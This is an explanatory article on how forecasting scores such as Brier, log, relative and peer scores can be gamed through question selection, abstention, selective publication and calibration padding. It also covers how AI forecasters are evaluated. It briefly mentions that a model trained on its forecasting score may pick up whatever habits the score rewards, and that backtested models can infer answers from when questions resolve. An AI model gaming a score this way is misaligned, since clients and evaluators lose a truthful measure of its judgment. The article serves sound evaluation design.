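# Question selection, abstention and gaming in scored forecasting track records

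## What a forecasting score measures and what it leaves to the forecaster

A forecasting track record is the scored history of a forecaster's predictions on questions that have resolved. Forecasting platforms keep these records for people and, increasingly, for AI systems, and readers use them to decide whose judgment to trust on questions that are still open. Under the usual scores, forecasters can expect to do best on any single question they answer by reporting the probability they actually believe. But they still choose which questions to answer, when to answer them, and whether to copy someone else, and each of these choices can improve a record without any improvement in judgment.

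### Questions and scores

"Will Brent crude close above $90 a barrel on 31 August, according to a named exchange?" is a resolvable question because it has a date, a threshold and a source. Nobody can score a forecast on "Will oil prices stay high?", because two people could look at the same prices in August and disagree about the answer. Resolving a question means settling it by its published criteria, usually as Yes or No.

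The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some publications add up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles all of these numbers.)

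The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 after a Yes and −1.61 after a No. Higher is better, and 0 is the maximum. The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened gets a log score of minus infinity. The forecasting platform Metaculus points out in its *Scores FAQ* that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. It therefore limits forecasts on Yes-or-No questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

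The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, the expected Brier score for any report is 0.8 times its score after a Yes plus 0.2 times its score after a No. The same formula gives the expected log score.

| Report | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
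|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.545 |

Reporting a probability above or below what the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse. The 90% report scores best after a Yes, which is the likely outcome, but its larger penalty after a No outweighs that gain on average.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.68 from reporting 80%, 0.74 from reporting 90% and 0.80 from reporting 100%, so the best strategy is to report 100%.

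### Difficulty and skill in one number

Suppose that the true probability of Yes is q and the forecaster reports p. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

**expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².**

The second term is the forecaster's error. It is zero when p equals q, which is another way to see that the score is proper. The first term depends only on the question, not on p. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event is a coin flip, and close to zero when the event is nearly certain to go one way. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, derive this first term as the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true probability exactly.

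A raw average of Brier scores therefore mixes difficulty with skill. A forecaster who answers only questions with a true probability of 50%, and reports 50% each time, has an expected score of 0.25, the best possible on those questions. A second forecaster answers questions with a true probability of 5% and reports 15%. His expected score is 0.0575, of which 0.0475 comes from the questions and 0.01 from his error. He would beat her by a wide margin on a leaderboard of average Brier scores, even though only he misjudged the probabilities. The log score also splits into a part due to the question and a part due to the forecaster, though with different formulas, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

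Calibration, another common test of a record, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is useful, but a forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster splits the same questions into two groups of 50. She gives 90% to each question in the first group, where 45 resolve Yes, and 10% to each in the second, where 5 do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.09. She does better because of her discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasting, it listed accuracy, calibration and discrimination as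 separate things to evaluate.

The example also shows that the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Each question was a coin flip for the forecaster with no information, but had a probability of 90% or 10% for the one who had done the research. So q is best understood as the probability given everything a forecaster could reasonably have known at the time, and the first term as the uncertainty that remains even with that knowledge. Nobody observes q, only whether the question resolved as 1 or 0, so nobody can tell from the score alone how much of a bad result came from the question and how much from the forecaster.

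### What a proper score does not cover

Properness is a promise about one question, already chosen, at one moment, scored by itself. Real track records break each of those conditions.

Forecasters usually choose which questions to answer and when. An honest and exactly correct forecast on a hard question can lower a good average score, so a forecaster can protect that average by skipping the question. Many questions also become easier as the deadline approaches, so forecasts made on the opening day and in the final week differ in difficulty. Metaculus treats a question that is open for a year as if each day were a separate question. It requires each day's weight to be set in advance, because if the weight depends on how the question turns out, forecasters can score better by giving a dishonest forecast.

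A scoring formula uses only a probability and an outcome, so it doesn't measure whose information the forecast contains. A forecaster who copies a probability from the crowd forecast (an aggregate of many forecasters' probabilities, such as their median) gets the same score as one who reached that probability after a week of research. Forecasters' incentives also depend on how the total score is used. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster aims to finish first, which may require a bold forecast that he or she does not believe.

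Under a proper score, such as the Brier score or the log score, forecasters get their best expected score on a given question by reporting the probability they believe. Forecasters also make choices that the score doesn't govern, such as which questions to answer and when to abstain. This isn't a defect in the scores, but platforms have to make separate rules for those choices.

### Goodhart's law and unintended gaming

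Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people or systems optimise for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. When little depends on a forecasting score, people pick questions out of curiosity or expertise or because a question is in the news, and some of the differences in difficulty may even out over a long record. Once a good average brings money or reputation, forecasters all have a reason to favour the questions and forecasting times that improve it. Differences in score then reflect how much each person does this, as well as how well each person forecasts.

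Sempere and Lawsen distinguish between what society wants, which is accurate probabilities, the formula a platform chooses to measure accuracy, and what forecasters personally care about, which may or may not be their score on that formula. Each of these can differ from the one before it. For instance, a score for being more accurate than one's rivals can reward a forecaster for persuading them of something false.

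Forecasters sometimes game their scores deliberately and quite openly. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, another forecasting platform, commenting on a question about a possible US antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No could come only years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score on the platform.

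But a tactic need not be deliberate. Sempere and Lawsen discuss a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The platform's scoring rule at the time had a flaw that rewarded overly high early forecasts on questions of this type, and they think the crowd's early forecasts were much too high. They do not think the forecasters planned this, and cite Lagerros's 2019 essay "Unconscious Economics" for the idea that people can end up doing what incentives reward without reasoning about the incentives.

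This can happen through feedback or selection. With feedback, a forecaster notices that a certain kind of answer tends to score well, takes this as a sign of good forecasting, and gives more answers like it. Sempere and Lawsen warn that users may interpret an imperfect reward scheme this way. With selection, nobody changes their behaviour. Some people already prefer questions with near-certain answers, or already forecast late, and they rise to the top of a leaderboard that favours that habit.

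Sempere and Lawsen apply the selection argument to the sharing of information. When forecasters compete on relative accuracy, those who explain their reasoning help their rivals, so forecasters who share less should rise in the rankings over time. Nine of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters at the time had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. This fits the argument, but without a figure for ordinary users we can't tell whether the leaders commented unusually rarely. The Thai case is also weaker evidence than it first looks, because a crowd can overestimate the chance of a dramatic event even without a scoring rule that encourages it.

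Although the evidence is thin, the argument matters in practice because a platform that looks only for cheats will miss distortions that arise through feedback or selection. Appealing to forecasters' honesty will not fix these distortions, since the forecasters may already be honest. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, recruits "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, so a flaw in that platform's score can also affect whose advice the company's clients later buy.

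### AI forecasters and the 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for forecasters, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in what he estimates was under 150 hours. The tournament included questions about the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

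When Metaculus announced the Cup series, it based the forecasting prize on time-averaged scores. Since March 2024, its standard tournament rule has been to add up each entrant's peer scores, which compare the entrant's log score with everyone else's on the same question, and to give 0 for any question left unanswered. If the summer Cup followed this rule, as seems likely, the winning bot had to be more accurate than the field on many questions and for much of the time they were open. The Hindustan Times similarly reports that the most points went to those who were "closest for longest".

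A sum of this kind also rewards forecasters for answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, which is below the middle. The matching ranks imply that everybody ahead of the bot was in that group of 54. Liang's first place holds in both comparisons, since whoever beats the whole field also beats its most frequent participants. But the hundreds of entrants behind him are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

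Direct comparisons suggest that the best bots and top human forecasters are nearly tied. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects as a strong human baseline, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to its Superforecasters in client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens recent tournament results to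 exhibition matches.

Clients are already buying this advice. The startup Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A client who asks such a system about next year cannot check the answer until then, so for now the client has to rely on the system's track record. That record may come from questions unlike the client's own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that strong results on ordinary questions have yet to carry over to the conditional questions policymakers most need answered, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Developers can also train a model on its forecasting score, and the model may then pick up any habit that the score favours.

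## Choosing easy questions and abstaining from hard ones

A forecaster who wants to protect a good average Brier score has a reason to skip hard questions, and Sempere and Lawsen worked out which ones to skip.

### Two theorems about skipping

According to Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 1, a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is less than 50%, should answer only questions whose true probability is below p or above 1 − p. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should answer only questions whose true probability is below 20% or above 80%, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

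To prove this, let q be the true probability that a new question resolves yes, and suppose the forecaster knows q and reports it. The forecaster's error is then zero, so the expected score is q(1 − q) by the formula in the previous section.

The expected score, q(1 − q), rises as q goes from 0% to 50% and falls symmetrically from 50% to 100%. If a forecaster's current average is p(1 − p), a new question with q between p and 1 − p has a higher, and therefore worse, expected score, so adding it worsens the average in expectation. A forecaster protecting an average of 0.16 would therefore skip every question with q between 20% and 80%.

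Theorem 2 holds whichever way the question resolves, not just in expectation. A forecaster who has done better than answering 50% to everything has an average score of b², where b is less than 50%. If they now report a probability r between b and 1 − b, their average is certain to get worse. When r is below 50%, the best possible score is r², from a No, and this is greater than b² because r is greater than b. When r is 50% or more, the best possible score is (1 − r)², from a Yes, and this is greater than b² because 1 − r is greater than b.

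| Average Brier score so far | True probabilities that worsen it in expectation | Forecasts that worsen it whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 30% to 70% | 46% to 54% |
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.0475 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |

Both ranges widen as the record improves. If a forecaster with an average of 0.16 then answers only questions with a true probability of 10%, the average will drift towards 0.09, where a question at 15% is no longer worth answering. Forecasters with the best averages therefore have the most to lose from a hard question. Theorem 1 also assumes perfect knowledge. Real forecasters make errors, which worsen their expected score, so they should skip even more questions.

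These results are consistent with the Brier score being proper, because the theorems compare answering with not answering. On a leaderboard that ranks forecasters by average score, skipping a question has the same effect as answering it and scoring exactly one's current average.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a tournament has ten questions, five with a true probability of 5% and five with a true probability of 50%. Ana knows all ten probabilities and reports them. Her expected score is 0.0475 on each easy question and 0.25 on each hard one, so her expected average is (5 × 0.0475 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 0.149. Ben answers only the five easy questions and says 10% each time. His expected average is 0.0475 + (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.050.

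Ben's record looks three times better than Ana's, although she knew more about every question he answered. If he had also answered the hard questions, with 50% on each, his expected average would have been 0.150, slightly worse than hers. His misjudgment of the easy questions worsens his average by 0.0025, while his choice of questions improves it by 0.100, forty times as much.

Ana is also unlikely to beat Ben by luck. If the events are independent, Ben finishes ahead unless at least two of the five unlikely events happen, which has about a 2% chance. Ana could have used Ben's method. Her expected average was 0.0475 after the five easy questions, and by Theorem 1 she should have stopped there.

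### Whether good forecasters choose differently

Ben is hypothetical, and real forecasters may not behave like him. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) asked in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently, and whether these choices help to estimate ability.

Psychologists use item response models for tests such as the SAT. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains the idea with a maths exam. An easy problem does little to distinguish a moderate student from a strong one, since both will probably solve it, but it can separate two weak students. An item response model therefore estimates the properties of each problem and the ability of each person together. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock adapted the method to probability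 forecasts and applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament. In their 2017 paper, they then extended a model of this kind to include data on which questions each person had chosen. They compared it with a simpler model and examined its assumption of unidimensionality, roughly that a single trait is enough to describe each forecaster.

Merkle and colleagues found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones. Their model could use this tendency, and they concluded that adding selection data to the forecasts can improve estimates of ability.

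The result is evidence against the simplest account of gaming, in which the top forecasters are the most selective about which questions they answer. It doesn't rule out gaming, because it concerns only how many questions people answer, and someone can answer many while still avoiding those whose outcomes are most uncertain. It also doesn't mean that answering more questions makes anyone a better forecaster. Atanasov and Himmelstein, who list question choice and general activity among the possible signs of skill, stress that the relationships they review are correlational. More active forecasters may just be more interested or have more time.

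The finding suggests that unanswered questions carry some information, which a plain average discards. Merkle and colleagues mention that their model could encourage people to take part, since answering would count in their favour. But a platform that openly rewarded answering would make it a weaker sign of ability, because weak forecasters could also answer many questions, for instance by copying the crowd forecast.

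### When somebody else picks the questions

A tournament can stop Ben by making everyone answer the same questions, but whoever writes the questions then has a large influence on who wins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a set of 100 questions. Half have a base rate of 50%, meaning that events of that kind happen half the time, and half are about rare events with a base rate of 5%.

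One forecaster, a rare-event specialist, predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips and forecasts 50% for each. She scores 0 on the rare events and 0.25 on the coin flips, for an average of 0.125. The other, a coin-flip specialist, knows nothing about the rare events, forecasts 5% for each and scores 0.0475 on them. But he has some insight into the coin flips and scores 0.15 on them. His average is about 0.10, so he ranks first.

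Whether skill at very rare events can make up for being worse at telling 40% events from 60% events depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues say that no amount of such skill can, but half of the questions in their example are coin flips. With 90 rare-event questions and 10 coin flips, the rare-event specialist would do better, averaging 0.025 against the coin-flip specialist's 0.058. The rare-event specialist moves ahead when rare events make up about 68% of the set. A client who wants warning of disasters would probably prefer the rare-event specialist in either case.

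A firm that sells forecasts can make its record look better by writing its own questions and choosing ones that look harder than they are. "Will the finance minister resign before the end of March?" sounds difficult when the newspapers are full of rumours. But if ministers in that position rarely leave within a given quarter, 3% might be an accurate forecast, with an expected Brier score of about 0.03. A hundred questions like this would produce an impressive average. This works less well once clients start bringing their own questions.

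Researchers can also make a question set too easy by accident. Paleka and colleagues examine backtests, in which researchers give a model only the information available at some past date and then ask about events that have since resolved. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can infer that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution made at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset trivial, and at least 10% in another. In a dataset generated from news articles, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the Yes-or-No questions correctly.

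News articles also mostly report things that happened. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question writer working from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about it. Paleka and colleagues recommend that backtests use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes the logical shortcut, but it doesn't make the topics representative. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defence, and 3,220 of those came from a single database of armed conflicts.

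Forecasters can also wait until the outcomes are known and publish only their good results. Suppose a consultant privately gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. Her average score over all 100 is 0.21. If she publishes only the 70 successes, it is 0.09. Ben took a small risk that his unlikely events would happen, but she takes none. A better scoring formula would not help, because it could apply only to the forecasts she discloses. Readers need a full list of her forecasts, and someone else should hold that list before the outcomes are known. The same problem arises when a developer enters many bots and advertises the best one.

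### Padding a calibration curve

A calibration curve groups a forecaster's predictions by stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened. Forecasters can improve both the curve and their average score by choosing which predictions go into each group.

Suppose a forecaster has given 70% to 20 events and only 10 of them happened. She then finds 20 questions on which she believes Yes is 90% likely, and reports 70% on all of them. If 18 of them resolve Yes, as expected, the group contains 28 successes out of 40, which is exactly 70%, and the curve no longer shows her earlier overconfidence. Her Brier score still reflects it, and each padded question has an expected score of 0.13, which is worse than the 0.09 expected from an honest 90%.

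The same forecaster can also pad her record with honest forecasts. If she adds 180 routine questions of a kind that resolves Yes 70% of the time, and says 70% to each, she can expect 136 successes in 200, or 68%. Her 20 poor forecasts then have little effect on the overall rate.

Useful forecasts can also make a calibration curve look worse. Paleka and colleagues take the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 becomes pope. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because 20% of her 10% group came true and none of her 0.5% group did, but anyone who wants to know who will be pope would prefer her forecast. Her calibration looks worse partly because the sample is small. At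 most one of the five front-runners can win a single conclave, so the 10% group can only come out at 0% or 20%. Her Brier score is still better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

### Passing calibration tests without knowledge

The forecasters in these examples use at least some knowledge of base rates. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that forecasters can be well calibrated without any. A fixed forecasting rule can always fail, because the weather could be dry whenever the rule gives rain a chance of 50% or more and wet whenever it gives less. Every group of forecasts would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as he likes in the long run, whatever the weather.

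In a simplified version of the argument, the forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each number, he tallies how many more rainy days there have been than his forecasts of that number implied. The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. If any tally is exactly zero, he forecasts that number. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 30% and 40%, where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. He picks one of the two at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero. Rain moves the 30% tally further from zero if he chose 30%, or the 40% tally closer to zero if he chose 40%. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so over many days the imbalances become small compared with the number of forecasts, to within the spacing between the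 round numbers.

The forecaster uses only his own past forecasts and their results, but he needs many of them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that Foster and Vohra's method keeps total error within a limit that grows with the two-thirds power of the number of forecasts. The limit on average error per forecast therefore shrinks with the cube root of that number, so halving the average error can take eight times as many forecasts.

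Adding more calibration tests does not necessarily help. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result to any countable list of calibration tests, including the list of all those a computer could carry out. A forecaster who knows the list can pass every test on it at once, although his method may be one no computer could run.

Probably no human forecaster has built a reputation this way, but the theorem still limits what a reader can infer from a good calibration curve, even a long one on questions the forecaster did not choose. Comparing Brier scores on the same days would usually expose the trick, because this forecaster, unlike someone who knows about the weather, can't tell wet days from dry ones.

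### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Conversely, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may not get the best calibration result by reporting them honestly. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with blocks of three questions, in which the first is a fair coin flip, the second always resolves No and the third always resolves Yes. An honest forecaster who knows this says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin flips will rarely split exactly evenly (45 or 55 Yeses would be quite normal), so the honest forecaster usually shows some calibration error.

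A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the coin flip. If it comes up Yes, he says 50% on the second question, which he knows will be No. If it comes up No, he answers the second question honestly and says 50% on the third, which he knows will be Yes. Each block adds exactly one Yes and one No to his 50% group, so his calibration is perfect. But his average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083, because in every block he reports 50% on a question whose answer he knows.

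Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if honest forecasting gives the best expected result, or close to it. They found that almost all existing measures fail this test badly. For one common measure, they prove that a forecaster can score much better by being dishonest on any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%. Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they don't isolate calibration, because even a forecaster who correctly gives each fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads gets a large penalty.

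Their own measure applies an existing calibration test to a random subset of the forecasts. The strategic forecaster relies on cancelling past imbalances, which he can't do reliably without knowing which forecasts will count. Honest forecasting is then optimal up to a constant factor.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses U-calibration, which takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. This worst case doesn't reward honesty, even though each rule does by itself. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who estimates tumour risks. If a hospital judges her by an untruthful measure, she has an incentive to report risks she doesn't believe so that her record looks better calibrated. The paper's main result is a simple way to make calibration measures exactly truthful in the batch setting. This setting is easier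 than the sequential one because forecasters can't adjust later answers in response to earlier results.

These definitions all take the list of questions as given. A truthful measure would remove the incentive to say 50% when the outcome is certain, but a forecaster could still dilute a bad group of forecasts by adding well-chosen routine questions and answering them honestly.

### The case for letting forecasters choose

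Platforms should sometimes want forecasters to choose their questions. Nobody can research everything, and a specialist in Thai politics will probably contribute more by spending the week on Thai politics than by guessing at oil prices. Sempere and Lawsen accept that skipping questions is not necessarily a problem, since it may lead forecasters to allocate their attention better. They are less comfortable with Philip Tetlock's advice to would-be superforecasters, "Focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off." A forecaster who picks easier questions does not help people who need an answer to a hard one.

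Some experiments support letting people choose their questions. Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers (2018) found that crowds' combined answers to general knowledge questions were more accurate when people could choose which questions to answer than when the questions were assigned. This is probably because people have a reasonable idea of what they know, so each question attracts those who know the answer.

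Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, doubted that this would carry over to forecasting. People can often tell whether they remember the answer to a general knowledge question, but forecasters have to judge whether they are good at predicting or researching something that has not happened yet. Widmer and colleagues ran two studies with novices recruited online, using 25 questions on subjects such as the price of gold and approval of the Russian government.

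In the first study, 307 people ranked the questions by preference and then forecast three of them. Everyone received their top three, but the researchers told one group that they had got their choices and the other that their questions had been picked at random. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups (p = 0.64). This tested only whether people forecast better when they believe they have a choice, because both groups answered the questions they liked best.

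In the second study, 270 people each forecast three questions from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with a menu of 3 had no choice. Accuracy again did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.71). People with larger menus did report knowing more about their topics, apparently because they had used the choice to pick subjects that felt familiar.

Participants had a reason to game their scores by picking easy questions, because the most accurate 10% shared a $500 bonus. Yet people with 25 questions to choose from did not get better scores than people with no choice. Either they didn't look for easy questions or they couldn't recognise them. But the sessions lasted about an hour, the participants were beginners, and the samples were too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. A forecaster who has watched hundreds of questions resolve may be much better at picking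 questions that are easy or that suit their expertise.

Widmer and colleagues suggest giving forecasters a broad mix of questions early in a tournament to learn what each is good at. Organisers could then assign questions accordingly and give more choice to forecasters who have shown that they judge their own strengths well. A platform can also let people choose freely without ranking them by raw averages. Free choice may improve the crowd forecast by bringing knowledgeable people to each question, but it distorts comparisons between individual records.

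### Abstaining to inform and abstaining to look good

Separating a question's uncertainty from the forecaster's own error helps to distinguish useful abstention from abstention that flatters the forecaster's record. A forecaster who skips a question because their own error would be large is telling readers that other people know more about it, so readers can ask someone else. A forecaster who skips a question because it is very uncertain may know as much about it as anyone, and is withholding a forecast because the honest answer is close to 50%.

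A forecast of 50% can be useful. Suppose a shipping company asks whether a strait will close next month, and Ana, after careful research, puts the chance at 50%. The company can then buy insurance or plan a second route. If Ben leaves the question blank, the company can't tell whether he found it too uncertain, knew nothing about it, or never read it. Yet Ana's 50% is one of the answers that would hurt her raw average score most, while Ben's blank is treated the same whatever his reason for leaving it. Corrections for difficulty try to remove the question's uncertainty from the comparison, so that only the forecaster's error counts.

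Openly declining a question is more useful than leaving it blank. If Ben writes "I don't follow this region" when the question opens, the company learns where his knowledge stops, and it can later check whether he keeps to that reason or answers questions about the region when they look easy. Readers of his record also need to see how many questions he answered and which ones he skipped. "0.050 on five of ten questions" looks weaker than "0.050", and a list of the missing five would show that he had skipped every question with a probability near 50%.

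## Relative and difficulty-adjusted scores

One way to correct for difficulty is to score somebody else's forecast on the same question and subtract it. If the true probability is q, the forecaster reports p and the crowd forecast is c, both expected Brier scores contain the same uncertainty term, q(1 − q), so it cancels:

**expected relative Brier score = (p − q)² − (c − q)².**

Sempere and Lawsen define the relative Brier score as the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's. On average, this leaves the forecaster's error minus the crowd's error. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the crowd.

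Suppose the crowd forecasts 10% on each easy question, where the true probability is 5%, and 60% on each hard one, where it is 50%. The crowd's squared error against the true probability is 0.0025 on each easy question and 0.01 on each hard one. Ana reports the true probability on all ten questions, so her expected scores are the negatives of those errors, averaging −0.00625. Ben forecasts 10% on the five easy questions and skips the rest, so he matches the crowd and scores 0. Ana now correctly ranks ahead of him.

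Subtracting the crowd's score also preserves the incentive to be honest. Forecasters can't change the crowd's score, so the report with the best expected score is the same as before. This holds exactly only if the crowd forecast excludes the forecaster's own prediction. Metaculus's older relative score, a log-score version of the same idea, did this by using the median of everyone else's predictions.

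The question's uncertainty cancels only on average, so luck still matters a great deal. When Ana says 50% and the crowd says 60%, her relative score is +0.09 after a Yes and −0.11 after a No. Her expected lead is 0.01, but each result is 0.10 above or below that. She would need about 400 such questions before her lead reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

### The average of the other forecasters

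Most forecasters had negative scores under Metaculus's older relative score, where higher was better, because the crowd forecast is hard to beat. In its notes on the scoring redesign of late 2023, Metaculus says many people found this demoralising and were discouraged from entering tournaments. Any improvement in how the platform combined forecasts would also have lowered everyone's scores. Metaculus replaced the relative score with the peer score, an idea it credits to Sempere.

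A peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of the other forecasters. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 30%, and the question resolves Yes. Their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −1.204. The second and third average −0.857, so the first forecaster's peer score is 100 × (−0.223 + 0.857) = 63.4. The others get 20.3 and −83.7. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

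Beating the average forecaster is easier than beating the crowd forecast, because individual errors partly cancel when forecasts are combined. The average of several people's Brier scores equals the Brier score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If two people say 40% and 80%, their mean is 60% and the variance is 0.04. On one of the hard questions, Ana's 50% would have an expected score of −0.01 against their mean forecast, but −0.05 against the average of their two scores. Even someone who copied the mean forecast would have an expected score of −0.04 against that average.

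The choice of benchmark affects which questions are worth answering. Forecasters scored against the crowd forecast gain most on questions where the crowd is wrong. With a peer score, they also gain where the other forecasters disagree widely, even if the crowd forecast is accurate.

### Standardised scores

Researchers sometimes standardise scores within each question by subtracting the question's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The division stops a few questions with very spread-out scores from dominating a record. Atanasov and Himmelstein place this method at the simple end of difficulty adjustments and item response models at the complex end.

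But the spread depends on how the question resolves, so standardised scores are not proper. Suppose the other forecasters say 5%, 10% and 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.008 after a No and 0.073 after a Yes, about nine times as large. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks a large loss after a Yes and magnifies a small gain after a No. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected standardised score by reporting about 1%.

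An organiser could avoid this problem by fixing the divisor before the question resolves, for instance by basing it on the spread of the forecasts instead of the spread of the scores.

### Choosing questions that the crowd gets wrong

Ana's average relative score is −0.00625 over all ten questions. Dropping the five easy ones would improve it to −0.01, even though she knows more than the crowd about those too. In general, a forecaster whose average relative Brier score is r should answer only questions on which the expected relative score is below r (Sempere and Lawsen, Theorem 3). Any other question worsens the average or leaves it unchanged.

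For a forecaster who knows the true probability, the expected relative score is −(c − q)², which depends only on how wrong the crowd is. With an average of −0.00625, Ana should answer only questions on which the crowd is off by more than about 8 percentage points. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or lower. If that figure is taken at face value, a perfectly informed forecaster with an average of −0.05 should answer only questions on which the crowd is off by more than 22 points.

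They are most concerned about questions on which the crowd is confident. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Her forecast of 0% scores −0.0025, which would worsen a good average. But if the event is a disaster, people preparing for it would badly want to know that the risk is zero.

This kind of selection does less harm than skipping toss-ups, because it directs forecasters to questions where they can correct the crowd. But it still makes their averages hard to compare, and their records will look better than their performance would be on questions a client chooses.

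### TimeSeek

To select questions this way, a forecaster must be able to tell in advance where the crowd is likely to be wrong. The crowd forecast itself may help. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten AI models on 150 markets from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on future events. Each model forecast every market at five points in the market's life, without seeing the price. The results below are for models with access to web search.

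The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a model with half the market's Brier score gets +0.5 and one with double gets −1. No model beat the market over the whole set, but seven of the ten did on toss-ups, where the price was between 40% and 60%. All ten did clearly worse than the market on near-certain questions, where the price was below 10% or above 90%.

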